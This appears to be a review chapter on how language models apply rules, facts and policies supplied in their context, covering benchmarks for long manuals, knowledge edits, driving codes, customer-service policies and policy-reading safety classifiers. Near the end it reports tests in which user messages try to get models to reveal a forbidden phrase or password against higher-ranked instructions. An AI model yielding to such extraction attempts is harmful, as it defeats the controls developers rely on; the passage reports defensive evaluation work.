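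This helps explain why search tools don't solve the problem. A tool that retrieves passages related to the question will find the part about missing events but may miss the rule about how to report them. Zhong and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for retrieving information or checking answers, and none beat GPT-5.1's ordinary score by more than one point. However, all 12 scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that each method ran on only 300 tasks, whereas the ordinary score covers all 1,899. With 300 tasks, a score of about 22% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit.

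The paper's own method has four steps. The model reads the context and lists every requirement the answer must satisfy. It then writes a draft with the list in view, checks the draft against each item, and repairs any violations. The weights stay fixed, and the model never sees the task's rubrics.

| Model | Ordinary score | With the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.55% | 28.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.14% | 22.31% |
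| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.14% | 19.42% |

The content of the list matters. When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the lists so that they no longer matched the tasks, scores fell below the ordinary level. Scores didn't improve when the model spent the same amount of computation on general criticism of the draft, or when it wrote the answer before the list.

When asked to list the requirements, the model covered 94.4% of the rubrics about local rules. So it could usually find these rules but didn't reliably apply them when it answered directly. Similarly, GPT-4 could count correctly in base 9 but often made mistakes when adding. However, the prompt included sample lists from other tasks to show the model what a good list looks like. The model may also have learned from them what sort of requirement the graders look for, which a user with a new document would have to explain separately.

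GPT-5.1 gained least on rule systems, where its score rose from 23.2% to 25.2%, compared with a rise from 21.1% to 29.2% on procedures. A list of requirements can help a model include a warning or use a certain format, but the model still has to carry out a proof or work out a game position itself. Gemini 3 Pro gained about four points on rule systems, so the difference may not hold for every model.

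### Notes for a single context

The model has to write a new list of requirements for each task. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write notes that apply to every task about the same context. Their system, Ctx2Skill, produces a short text file of rules and procedures, which they call skills. The model then receives this file and the full context whenever it answers a question.

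The system writes the notes by setting itself practice tasks, without being given correct answers or changing any weights. One copy of a language model reads the context and writes tasks with rubrics, a second tries to solve them using the notes so far, and a third grades the answers. Further copies look for a pattern in the failures, identify what the notes lack and rewrite them. If the tasks are too easy, the system also revises a separate set of notes on how to write harder ones. The cycle then repeats.

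The practice tasks can become too extreme. After several rounds, they may concentrate on obscure cases, and the notes fill up with advice that is useless for ordinary questions. Si and colleagues therefore don't automatically keep the last version. In each round, they save the hardest failure and the easiest success, where there are any, and at the end they test every version of the notes on all the saved tasks. They keep the version with the highest value of:

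(hard tasks solved + 1) / (hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1) / (easy tasks + 1)

Suppose there are five hard and five easy saved tasks. Notes that solve two hard tasks and three easy ones score 3/6 × 4/6, or 0.33. Notes that solve all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones score 1/6 × 6/6, or 0.17. Both versions solve five tasks, but the balanced one scores higher.

With the notes, GPT-4.1's score on CL-bench rose from 11.1% to 16.5%, GPT-5.1's from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. The notes contain only information already in the context, so the improvement must come from having the important rules in a shorter and clearer form. By contrast, the manuals that helped Gemini 3.7 Flash play ARC-AGI-3 supplied rules it would otherwise have had to discover.

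The notes can also be wrong. Language models write the practice tasks, the rubrics and the verdicts, so if they all misread a rule in the same way, the system cannot detect the error. A false rule in the notes could then affect every later answer about that context. A person who knows the subject could check a short file of rules fairly quickly, which is a practical advantage over corrections hidden in a model's weights.

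Raising the model's reasoning effort might achieve part of the gain from either method. Si and colleagues' starting score for GPT-5.1 was 21.1%, close to what Dou and colleagues measured at low reasoning effort, and raising the effort took the model to 23.7%. The notes brought it about two points higher. Zhong and colleagues' 28.14%, published in July 2026, is 4.4 points above the best score in the original paper. All of these results come from GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, so the increase reflects better use of the same weights and doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

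## An announced change and its consequences

A long manual is hard to follow because the model has to find the right rules and combine them. An announcement of a single change is easy to find, but it usually leaves the consequences unstated. Suppose a prompt includes a news report that Kenya has moved its capital from Nairobi to Mombasa, and a user from a foreign ministry asks which Kenyan city the ministry should open its first embassy in. The report doesn't mention embassies, so the model has to combine the new capital with what it learned in training, that embassies are usually in the capital. A model that answers "Nairobi" may still say "Mombasa" when asked to name the capital, which would show that it can repeat the change but didn't apply it to the embassy question.

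Most facts about Kenya should stay as they were. Nairobi is still the largest city, and the United Nations Environment Programme still has its headquarters there. A model that answered "Mombasa" when asked about either fact would be applying the change too widely.

### Following a change through

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the facts that have to change along with an edited one. It defines six kinds of test, five of which fit the Kenyan example.

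| What the test covers | Question after the move | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country has Mombasa as its capital? | Kenya |
| Facts about the new capital | Is Kenya's capital on the coast? | Yes |
| Facts that lead to Kenya | What is the capital of the country that contains Mount Kenya? | Mombasa |
| Other names for Kenya | What is the capital of the Republic of Kenya? | Mombasa |
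| Facts that should not change | What is Kenya's currency? | The shilling |

The sixth covers relations that can have several answers. For instance, if a prompt gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sister.

Most of the methods that Cohen and colleagues compared changed the model's weights. A simple alternative put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. It got the best scores on their set of about 5,000 factual changes, although they still saw "ample room for improvement".

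*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions that require combining two to four facts. In one question, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the animated film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two invented changes make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The answer is now Beijing, but the model has to recall that Watt worked for the university. A model that uses only the first change will answer "Glasgow".

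Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, keeps the weights fixed and stores the changes in a list outside the model. The model splits the question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each, and checks the draft against the list before going on. Here it might draft "Andrew Stanton", find the stored change, replace the name with "James Watt", and then ask who employed Watt. MeLLo did much better than the methods that edit weights. But the procedure prompts the model to check for a change at every step, so the result doesn't show whether the model would recognize a relevant change without that prompting. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for a question if it answered any one of three wordings correctly.

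### Several announcements at once

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) presented changes as 75 invented but plausible news items, each with five multiple-choice questions. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, 28, is not in the item, so the model has to apply the definition. When the item was in the prompt, Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights did well across the dataset, while those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion struggled.

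In *In-Context Alignment at Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Madan and Subramanian tested what happens as the number of changes grows. They used these news items and a second test of their own, which adds explicit rules that the model must follow to answer correctly. Larger models generally did better, but accuracy fell as the number of new facts in the prompt grew. A fact's position in the prompt had little effect overall, but when the prompt contained similar rules, models used those at the beginning and end more reliably than those in between.

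Madan and Subramanian also found that models often relied on superficial cues and struggled when a question required real inference. Some of the news questions can be answered from such cues. In one news item, Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and the model must pick the fastest man in the world from four options. Patel is the only option named in the item, so a model can pick him by matching names, which makes high scores on such questions weak evidence of carry-over.

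Position may matter more when the context contradicts itself, such as when it includes both an old document and the announcement that replaces it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 samples with conflicting evidence and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence. An announcement usually comes after the document it replaces, so this bias would favour the old version.

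### A software library with a new interface

Programmers often meet this problem when a library changes after a model's training and they put the new documentation in the prompt. One of Park and colleagues' invented news items concerns NumPy, a Python library for calculations on arrays of numbers. Many NumPy functions take an argument called "axis", which sets the direction of the calculation. In the news item, a new version also accepts the name "dim". The model must then give the output of np.sum(numbers, dim=0), where numbers is the array [[1, 2], [3, 4]].

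| Answer | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | The sum of each column, which is correct |
| 3 and 7 | The sum of each row |
| 10 | The sum of the whole array |
| An error about an unexpected argument | The old version of NumPy |

The model has to combine the new name from the prompt with what it learned in training about axis=0 to get 4 and 6. The fourth answer reverts to the old rule.

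This question shows the new argument in use, but in ordinary work the request may not hint at the change. Suppose that, according to its documentation, NumPy has renamed "axis" to "dim" and no longer accepts the old name, and the user asks for a function that averages each row of a table. The model should write np.mean(table, dim=1), even if the documentation's only example uses np.sum. It should also identify NumPy calls elsewhere in the user's files that will now fail because they use "axis". But it should keep "axis" in calls to pandas, a separate library that hasn't changed. The model's training data probably includes a lot of code that uses "axis", and the user's files may contain many more examples, so both training and part of the context favour the old name.

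A renamed argument is fairly easy to catch because the old name produces an error when the code runs. A model that can run its code can then go back to the documentation. A changed default is more dangerous because it may not produce an error. If np.sum began to add up each column by default, code that expected a total of 10 would get column sums of 4 and 6 instead.

### Questions that need both context and memory

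Making a model rely more on its context won't always help, because working out many consequences also requires knowledge from training. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this trade-off in *Task Matters*. For each model, they collected answers that stayed the same when the question was reworded. They then prepared passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity caused them, and the implausible one that a dance party did.

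Using the same passages, a model might have to copy a sentence, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or give both answers. Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered scores on the other tasks in all six models, including GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its memory. When it had to answer from memory alone, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. So despite explicit instructions, GPT-5.2 sometimes used its memory when it should have used the passage, and sometimes did the reverse.

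Sun and colleagues also added rationales to the plausible passages to explain why these contradicted the usual answer. The rationales made models rely more on the passage, which improved answers from the passage and worsened answers from memory. Repeating the passage to the same length improved answers from the passage at least as much and worsened answers from memory less. A long explanation of Kenya's move might similarly help a model name the new capital but make it more likely to put the UN headquarters in Mombasa.

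How strongly a model resists the context may depend on how it learned the old fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes how often a fact appeared in the training text from how consistently it was stated. For example, text about Kenya mostly gives the same capital, while text about Britain names many different people as the current prime minister.

The conflict can affect graders too. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model included the advice in its answer. GPT-4o, as the grader, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the answer matched the passage and the reference. Tests like CL-bench, in which a language model grades answers about invented or altered facts, could have the same problem.

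### Withdrawing a conclusion

The rule that embassies go in the capital has exceptions. Suppose the model is later told that Kenya has reserved a site in Kisumu, a third city, for all new embassies. It should no longer answer "Mombasa", even though the capital hasn't moved again. If it is told only about a new post office in Kisumu, it should still answer "Mombasa".

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this kind of revision with 900 generated conversations. They use made-up words such as "Kitylu" so that models cannot rely on facts from training. Each conversation starts with general rules and a conclusion, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the conclusion holds. In the default-reasoning conversations, new facts can override a general rule, and the model is also asked whether the latest fact strengthened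 the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. In the inheritance conversations, subcategories inherit the properties of their categories unless an exception blocks them.

Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model had just accepted the conclusion. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some of the models.

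| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 correctly withdrew a defeated conclusion only 3.5% of the time. It almost always kept its earlier answer, and so did far worse than random guessing among the three answers would have. The same stability helped when a fact was irrelevant. In some of the inheritance conversations, facts about unrelated categories made GPT-5.1 wrongly change its answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

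Extended reasoning nearly removed the gap in Qwen3-32B, but it does not do so reliably across models. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a 67-point gap on default reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how many of these conclusions a careful human reader would withdraw.

GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it revised its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. It seems to have identified the facts' effect without applying it to its answers. However, a correct label may depend partly on the model having just answered a question about the conclusion. When Sadhu and colleagues asked five other models about the fact's effect before asking about the conclusion, four labelled far fewer defeating facts correctly. Accuracy fell from 97% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80% to 41% for Qwen3-32B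 without extended reasoning. The fifth model, Gemma-4-E4B, improved from 0% to 35%.

### Why recalling the change isn't enough

A database can store Kenya's capital once and look it up whenever another answer depends on it, so changing that entry changes every such answer. A language model learns from text that contains the consequences of a fact as well as the fact itself. Its training text probably mentions many embassies in Nairobi, so the model can connect "embassy in Kenya" with "Nairobi" without first recalling the capital. The news report names a new capital but doesn't mention embassies. To answer "Mombasa" when asked where an embassy is, the model has to reason from the new capital instead of using the connection that gave the right answer throughout training.

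Researchers can locate this kind of failure by testing each step on its own. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), a study of weight edits, scores the changed fact, the unchanged fact and the two-step question separately. Suppose a model names the new capital 98% of the time and recalls that embassies go in the capital 95% of the time. If these errors are independent and the model always combines the two facts correctly, it should get about 93% of the embassy questions right. A score of 60% would mean it often fails to combine them or doesn't notice that the announcement matters.

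Even when a model notices a change, it may not apply it. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested models on facts that had changed since training and on facts that had not. Smaller models rarely detected a conflict between the context and their memory, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on it. When prompted to consider whether a fact could change, the models mentioned change more often but were no more accurate.

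The answer also depends on how the network weighs context against memory. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the activations along a single direction can shift this balance. A chain of thought can help if the model writes down that the capital is now Mombasa, but a question about embassies may not prompt it to do so.

### Putting the change in the weights instead

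A model can use the consequences of an announcement more reliably when the announcement is in its prompt than when it has been trained on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the data always gives the name before the description, but the test gives the description and asks for the name. With the dataset in the prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none, because it always chose names that had followed a description in its training data.

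The advantage of context over fine-tuning was smaller for reversals with nonsense words, such as working out from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. It was large for syllogisms, which require combining two statements. Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger dataset about 110 categories with invented names. Models fine-tuned on it did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answers. Context helped very little when the data included only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about it.

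Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data included the consequences of the facts. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the original facts in its context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the training data. On many of the tests, a model fine-tuned on the expanded data did better than a model with the facts in its prompt.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap and a similar remedy with their news items. The model wrote questions about each item and answered them with the item in its context. It then trained on the questions and answers without the item. In mathematics and coding, larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the item in the prompt. But when the training text included the item before each question, the model learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues attribute this to the item making the answer easy to predict,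 which leaves little error for training to correct.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026), a preprint from the company Judicial Mind, distinguishes reciting a rule from applying it. Each rule sorts groups of three whole numbers into those that fit and those that don't. The score is the probability that the model rates a random group that fits above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. With the rule in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.85. After 20 passes of training on the rule's text, it could recite the rule perfectly but scored 0.50 without the rule in the prompt.

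Training on the model's judgments worked much better than training on text because the model practised using the rule instead of repeating it. With the rule in its prompt, the model labelled new groups of numbers, and further training taught it to give the same labels without the rule. Over 100 games, each using one of 24 possible rules, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt. In a smaller run, this method also worked when it changed the same weights as the training on text, so the choice of weights doesn't explain why training on text failed.

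Stronger training can make it harder for the model to adopt other rules. In another run of 20 games, a higher learning rate and error-free labels raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.995. But when Saka gave the trained model a different rule in the prompt, it scored 0.59 on that rule, down from 0.77 before training.

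## Traffic codes and company policies supplied at run time

Rules trained into a model's weights are hard to update, so companies often supply laws and policies at run time, as text in the model's context. A driving assistant might be given the local traffic code, and a customer-service agent might be given the company's refund policy. Models did relatively well on the laws and regulations in CL-bench, but real policies often match common practice. A model that refunds a broken chair may be following the policy in its prompt, or it may have learned in training that shops usually refund broken goods. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to remove or change the policy and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

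### Turning right on red

A driver in San Francisco may turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City bans this unless a sign permits it. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that adapts driving plans to local rules like this one without training.

Suppose a driver from California in New York plans to turn right at a red light, and another driver honks. LLaDA receives the plan, a description of the scene, a note about the honking and the full text of the local driver's handbook. It prompts GPT-4 for one or two keywords that fit the situation, then searches the handbook for paragraphs containing them. GPT-4 uses these paragraphs to revise the original plan so that the driver does not turn right on red.

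The search leaves out most of the handbook because irrelevant rules can make the new plan worse. But it can miss a relevant rule that is worded differently in the handbook. LLaDA doesn't correct a driver's plan unprompted, so a human driver has to realise that something is wrong and ask for help.

Li and colleagues gave 24 people the relevant law and asked them to judge LLaDA's advice in eight situations. Participants judged that the advice strictly followed the law in 70.3% of cases and was very or extremely useful in 82.8%. The paper describes these figures as shares of participants, but they fit shares of 192 separate ratings, eight from each person. Participants did not rate another system's advice for comparison.

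In another test, a planning program called GPT-Driver learned to drive from data recorded in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, then planned routes in Boston, where traffic keeps right. With guidelines from LLaDA, the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Li and colleagues gave no margins of error, and the differences are too small to show that the local rules helped. Each plan covered only three seconds, so differences between the two traffic codes would rarely matter.

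They also found no dangerous advice in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians. This is reassuring about safety, but it isn't evidence that the system adopted a local rule, because drivers must stop at stop signs almost everywhere.

### The right rule and the wrong country

Later work has extended both the retrieval and the testing. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an agent that searches regional databases of laws, manuals and past cases. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests combinations of traffic rules and names the country in each question.

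*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) took the opposite approach and did not tell the model which country a scene was from. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions concern real driving scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The model has to infer the country from signs, licence plates and road markings, and the right answer to the same question can differ between countries.

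They tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, with and without the relevant rule in the prompt. They also removed the picture for three of the models. The table gives the percentage of questions these three answered correctly.

| Model | No rule | No rule, with reasoning | Right rule | No picture or rule | Right rule, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 45.5 | 66.4 |
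| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 | 47.2 | 64.6 |

Supplying the rule helped all seven models, while reasoning without it lowered the scores of five. The largest gains came on unfamiliar signs, such as Japan's stop sign, which is an upside-down triangle. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on questions about what was in Japanese scenes rose from 17.6% to 95.8% with the rule.

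However, the rule raised scores by 12 to 19 points with the picture and by 17 to 21 points without it. A model can't apply the rule to the scene without the picture, so some of the improvement probably came from choosing the option that best matched the rule's text. Ma and colleagues also point out that a cautious answer, such as slowing down, is often right whatever the scene.

When Ma and colleagues supplied a rule that didn't match the scene, accuracy fell noticeably. They treat this as a weakness, because the models relied on the text without checking it against the picture, but it is also evidence that the models were following the text. A car that retrieves its rules therefore needs to retrieve them for the right country, because the model may not catch a mistake. Giving the models the full handbook for all six countries did not reliably work better than giving them the one relevant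 rule.

Ma and colleagues then trained models to give the same answers without the rule as they had given with it. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score without a rule from 57.9% to 75.7% and made wrong rules less harmful. But with the right rule in its prompt, the trained model scored 71.6%, lower than without it. If the training makes a model less sensitive to all rules, including correct ones, the model could also be slower to follow a real change in the law. Saka's experiment with number rules had a similar side effect.

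### A customer-service agent with a rulebook

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as customer-service agents. The agent's prompt contains a company policy, and the agent can use tools to look up and change database records. A second language model plays the customer, who cannot see the policy. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this but allows the agent to cancel the booking and make a new one, so the agent has to refuse the change and suggest the alternative. The shop's policy lets an agent use the exchange tool only once per order. GPT-4o broke this rule by exchanging one item straight away, which left it unable to exchange the second.

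An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything it needed to. This makes scoring objective, but it can miss policy violations along the way. For example, an agent that returns an item without first getting the customer's confirmation may still pass.

### The chance of succeeding every time

A company needs its agent to apply the refund policy correctly to every customer with the same problem. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

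pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. With eight successes in ten attempts, there are 45 ways to choose two attempts and 28 ways to choose two successful ones, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed twice in a row 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), four times in a row about 41% of the time, and eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

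Another agent could average 80% by always succeeding at four fifths of the tasks and always failing at the rest. Its pass^8 would still be 80%. The two agents need different repairs because the second has specific problems that a developer can find and fix, while the first might fail on any task.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, succeeded at 61.2% of shop tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was just under 25%. That figure would have been only 2% if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, and 61.2% if the model had either always succeeded or always failed at each task.

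The table gives more recent scores from Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, for two models from late 2025.

| Model | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^4 | Shop, pass^1 | Shop, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 58% | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 44% | 87% | 75% |

Gemini's airline failures were mostly on the same tasks each time. If they had been spread evenly, its pass^4 would have been about 19%.

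A later version, τ²-bench, added a telecom company. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some telecom tasks require steps that only the customer can take, so the agent has to guide the customer through them. Choi and colleagues put the best telecom scores at about 98%, but they left the telecom tasks out of their study, partly because those tasks depend much less on the policy.

### Taking the policy away

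Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the prompt to see how much the models had been using it.

| Model | Shop, with policy | Shop, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

GPT-4o did nearly as well in the shop without the policy as with it, so most of its successes there came from common sense and the design of the tools. The airline has more arbitrary rules, such as baggage allowances that depend on membership level and cabin class, and GPT-4o's score fell by two thirds without them. GPT-3.5's score fell little in the airline because it had solved few of the tasks even with the rules.

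A high score in the shop is weak evidence of rule adoption unless the same model is also scored without the policy. Both models are now old, and the test doesn't show how much newer models depend on the policy text.

### Changing one clause

Choi and colleagues came close to testing an altered policy by using errors in the benchmark. They looked at tasks that four recent models consistently failed and found some where the answer key contradicted the written policy. For example, under the airline's policy, travel insurance gives a full refund when a customer cancels for health or weather reasons, but in the answer key, the agent also cancels insured flights for other reasons.

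They treated the answer key as what the company actually wanted and wrote three new tasks for each contradiction, for a total of 21 airline tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 1% of attempts with the original policy and 90% when a human had clarified each clause, for example by stating that the insurance covers other unforeseen circumstances. Its pass^4 with the clarifications was 87%.

The weights were the same, so the change in the text must have caused the change in behaviour. Gemini's 1% score therefore suggests that it followed the original wording. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30% with the original policy, so it more often acted as the answer key required, despite the text.

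This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can adopt a revised company rule, but the revisions were easy to accept. They mostly made the company more generous, in ways a customer might expect anyway. A policy that refunded only customers who had no insurance would be a harder test. The 21 tasks also come from just seven contradictions.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether an agent could work out the intended policy from feedback. After each task, a second model reviewed the conversation and the feedback and updated a set of notes on what each tool may be used for. When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", the agent succeeded in 31% of attempts at the new tasks. When the feedback also included what the agent should have done, the success rate rose to 74%.

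A correction could lead to the opposite mistake. After learning that insurance covers more than health and weather, the agent cancelled a flight for a customer who had chosen not to travel. The notes separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones only after another correction.

### When following the policy counts as an error

The contradictions also affect the ordinary scores. Since there are three new tasks per contradiction, seven of the 50 original airline tasks must have had a faulty answer key. An agent that always followed the written policy could therefore score no more than about 86%.

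Other tests of written policies have similar faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine of them. In one tax problem, the form requires the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The result is −$1,090, but the answer key uses that number in the next steps instead of zero. A model that follows the form calculates that the taxpayer owes $703, and the benchmark marks it wrong because the key gives a refund of $387. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

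In another benchmark, the scoring program deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. When Xiao and Cai corrected this, the share of answers it accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Scoring errors can also make models look better than they are. In one office task, an agent must tell managers whether their budgets are large enough, but the scoring program gives full credit for the wrong conclusion if the totals are right.

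Newer customer-service tests deal with imperfect policies more deliberately. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the model has to write the rulebook itself from emails, transcripts and other company records. Some of these records contradict each other, and a few rules are known only to the client. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) mentions an updated airline policy in another successor, τ³-Bench.

### Classifiers that read their policy

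Online platforms use classifiers to detect content that breaks their rules. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. Developers don't give it the policy itself, and if the policy changes, they have to relabel examples and retrain it.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Each takes a developer's policy and a piece of content as input, and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy before giving a verdict. For instance, a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and change its definition of cheating by editing the policy.

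OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. The training changed the weights, but OpenAI intended it to teach a general procedure for applying policies, so a policy written afterwards can still be a new rule.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy.

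| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The last two rows show the models before the extra training, which added 11 to 14 percentage points. The scores look low partly because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong, much as one failure does in pass^k. OpenAI didn't report how many policies each test included. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten.

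These figures don't show how well the models handle unfamiliar policies. OpenAI used its own internal test, whose policies may resemble those used in training. The models also scored well on two public datasets of harmful or toxic text, but a model relying on ordinary ideas of harm would produce many of the same labels. Neither of OpenAI's reports includes a reversed policy, such as one that allows insults and forbids compliments, which would help show whether the models were applying the policy or just recognising harmful text.

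The written reasoning isn't a reliable check either. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret, so a developer might see a verdict justified by a rule that isn't in the policy.

According to OpenAI, a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on complex risks, and it is much cheaper to run. OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look, but safety reasoning has still taken up as much as 16% of the total computation in some of its launches.

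### Which instruction comes first

Customers sometimes ask an airline's AI agent for something the airline's policy forbids. Developers train models to handle such conflicts by ranking instructions by source. In OpenAI's format for its open models, the system message ranks highest, then the product developer's message, then the user's message. If the airline's policy is in the developer message, a customer can't override the ban on changing basic economy flights. A customer can still ask for an answer in Dutch, because that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked message.

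OpenAI tested this order by forbidding a model to output a certain phrase or reveal a password, then having user messages try to get it to do so. The table gives the share of tests in which the model kept to the higher-ranking instruction. (The report repeats the larger model's name above the last column, apparently by mistake.)

| What the model must withhold | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
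|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, on the system's instruction | 91% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| Phrase, on the developer's instruction | 91% | 79% | 66% | 44% |
| Password, on the system's instruction | 97% | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| Password, on the developer's instruction | 100% | 99% | 95% | 92% |

All four models protected passwords much better than phrases, probably because passwords are normally secret and the instruction therefore matches what the models learned in training. Keeping a harmless phrase secret is an arbitrary rule, and the models depended more on the ranking itself when following it.

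The extra training for reading policies made the models 10 to 22 percentage points worse at withholding phrases. OpenAI doesn't know why, and it advises against using these models to talk to users directly. The models are open ones from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about larger and newer systems.

An agent can put company policy ahead of a customer's wishes and still respond to the customer's objections. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts an unauthorised exception for an upset customer as a violation, but not a refusal to make a cancellation that the policy forbids. Some policies also include instructions for handling objections. In 68 of the 132 customer-service cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the agent may offer to pass a refused request to a manager. In another five, the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps objecting.

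A ranking cannot resolve a conflict between two instructions of equal standing. For example, a company's written procedure may tell an assistant to send reports as PDFs, while the assistant's stored notes say that this user prefers spreadsheets. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies such conflicts between standing procedures and remembered preferences. Because neither source is officially right, it measures which one a model favours rather than accuracy. A company that wants a particular outcome has to say in the prompt which source takes priority.

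### Rules over a long session

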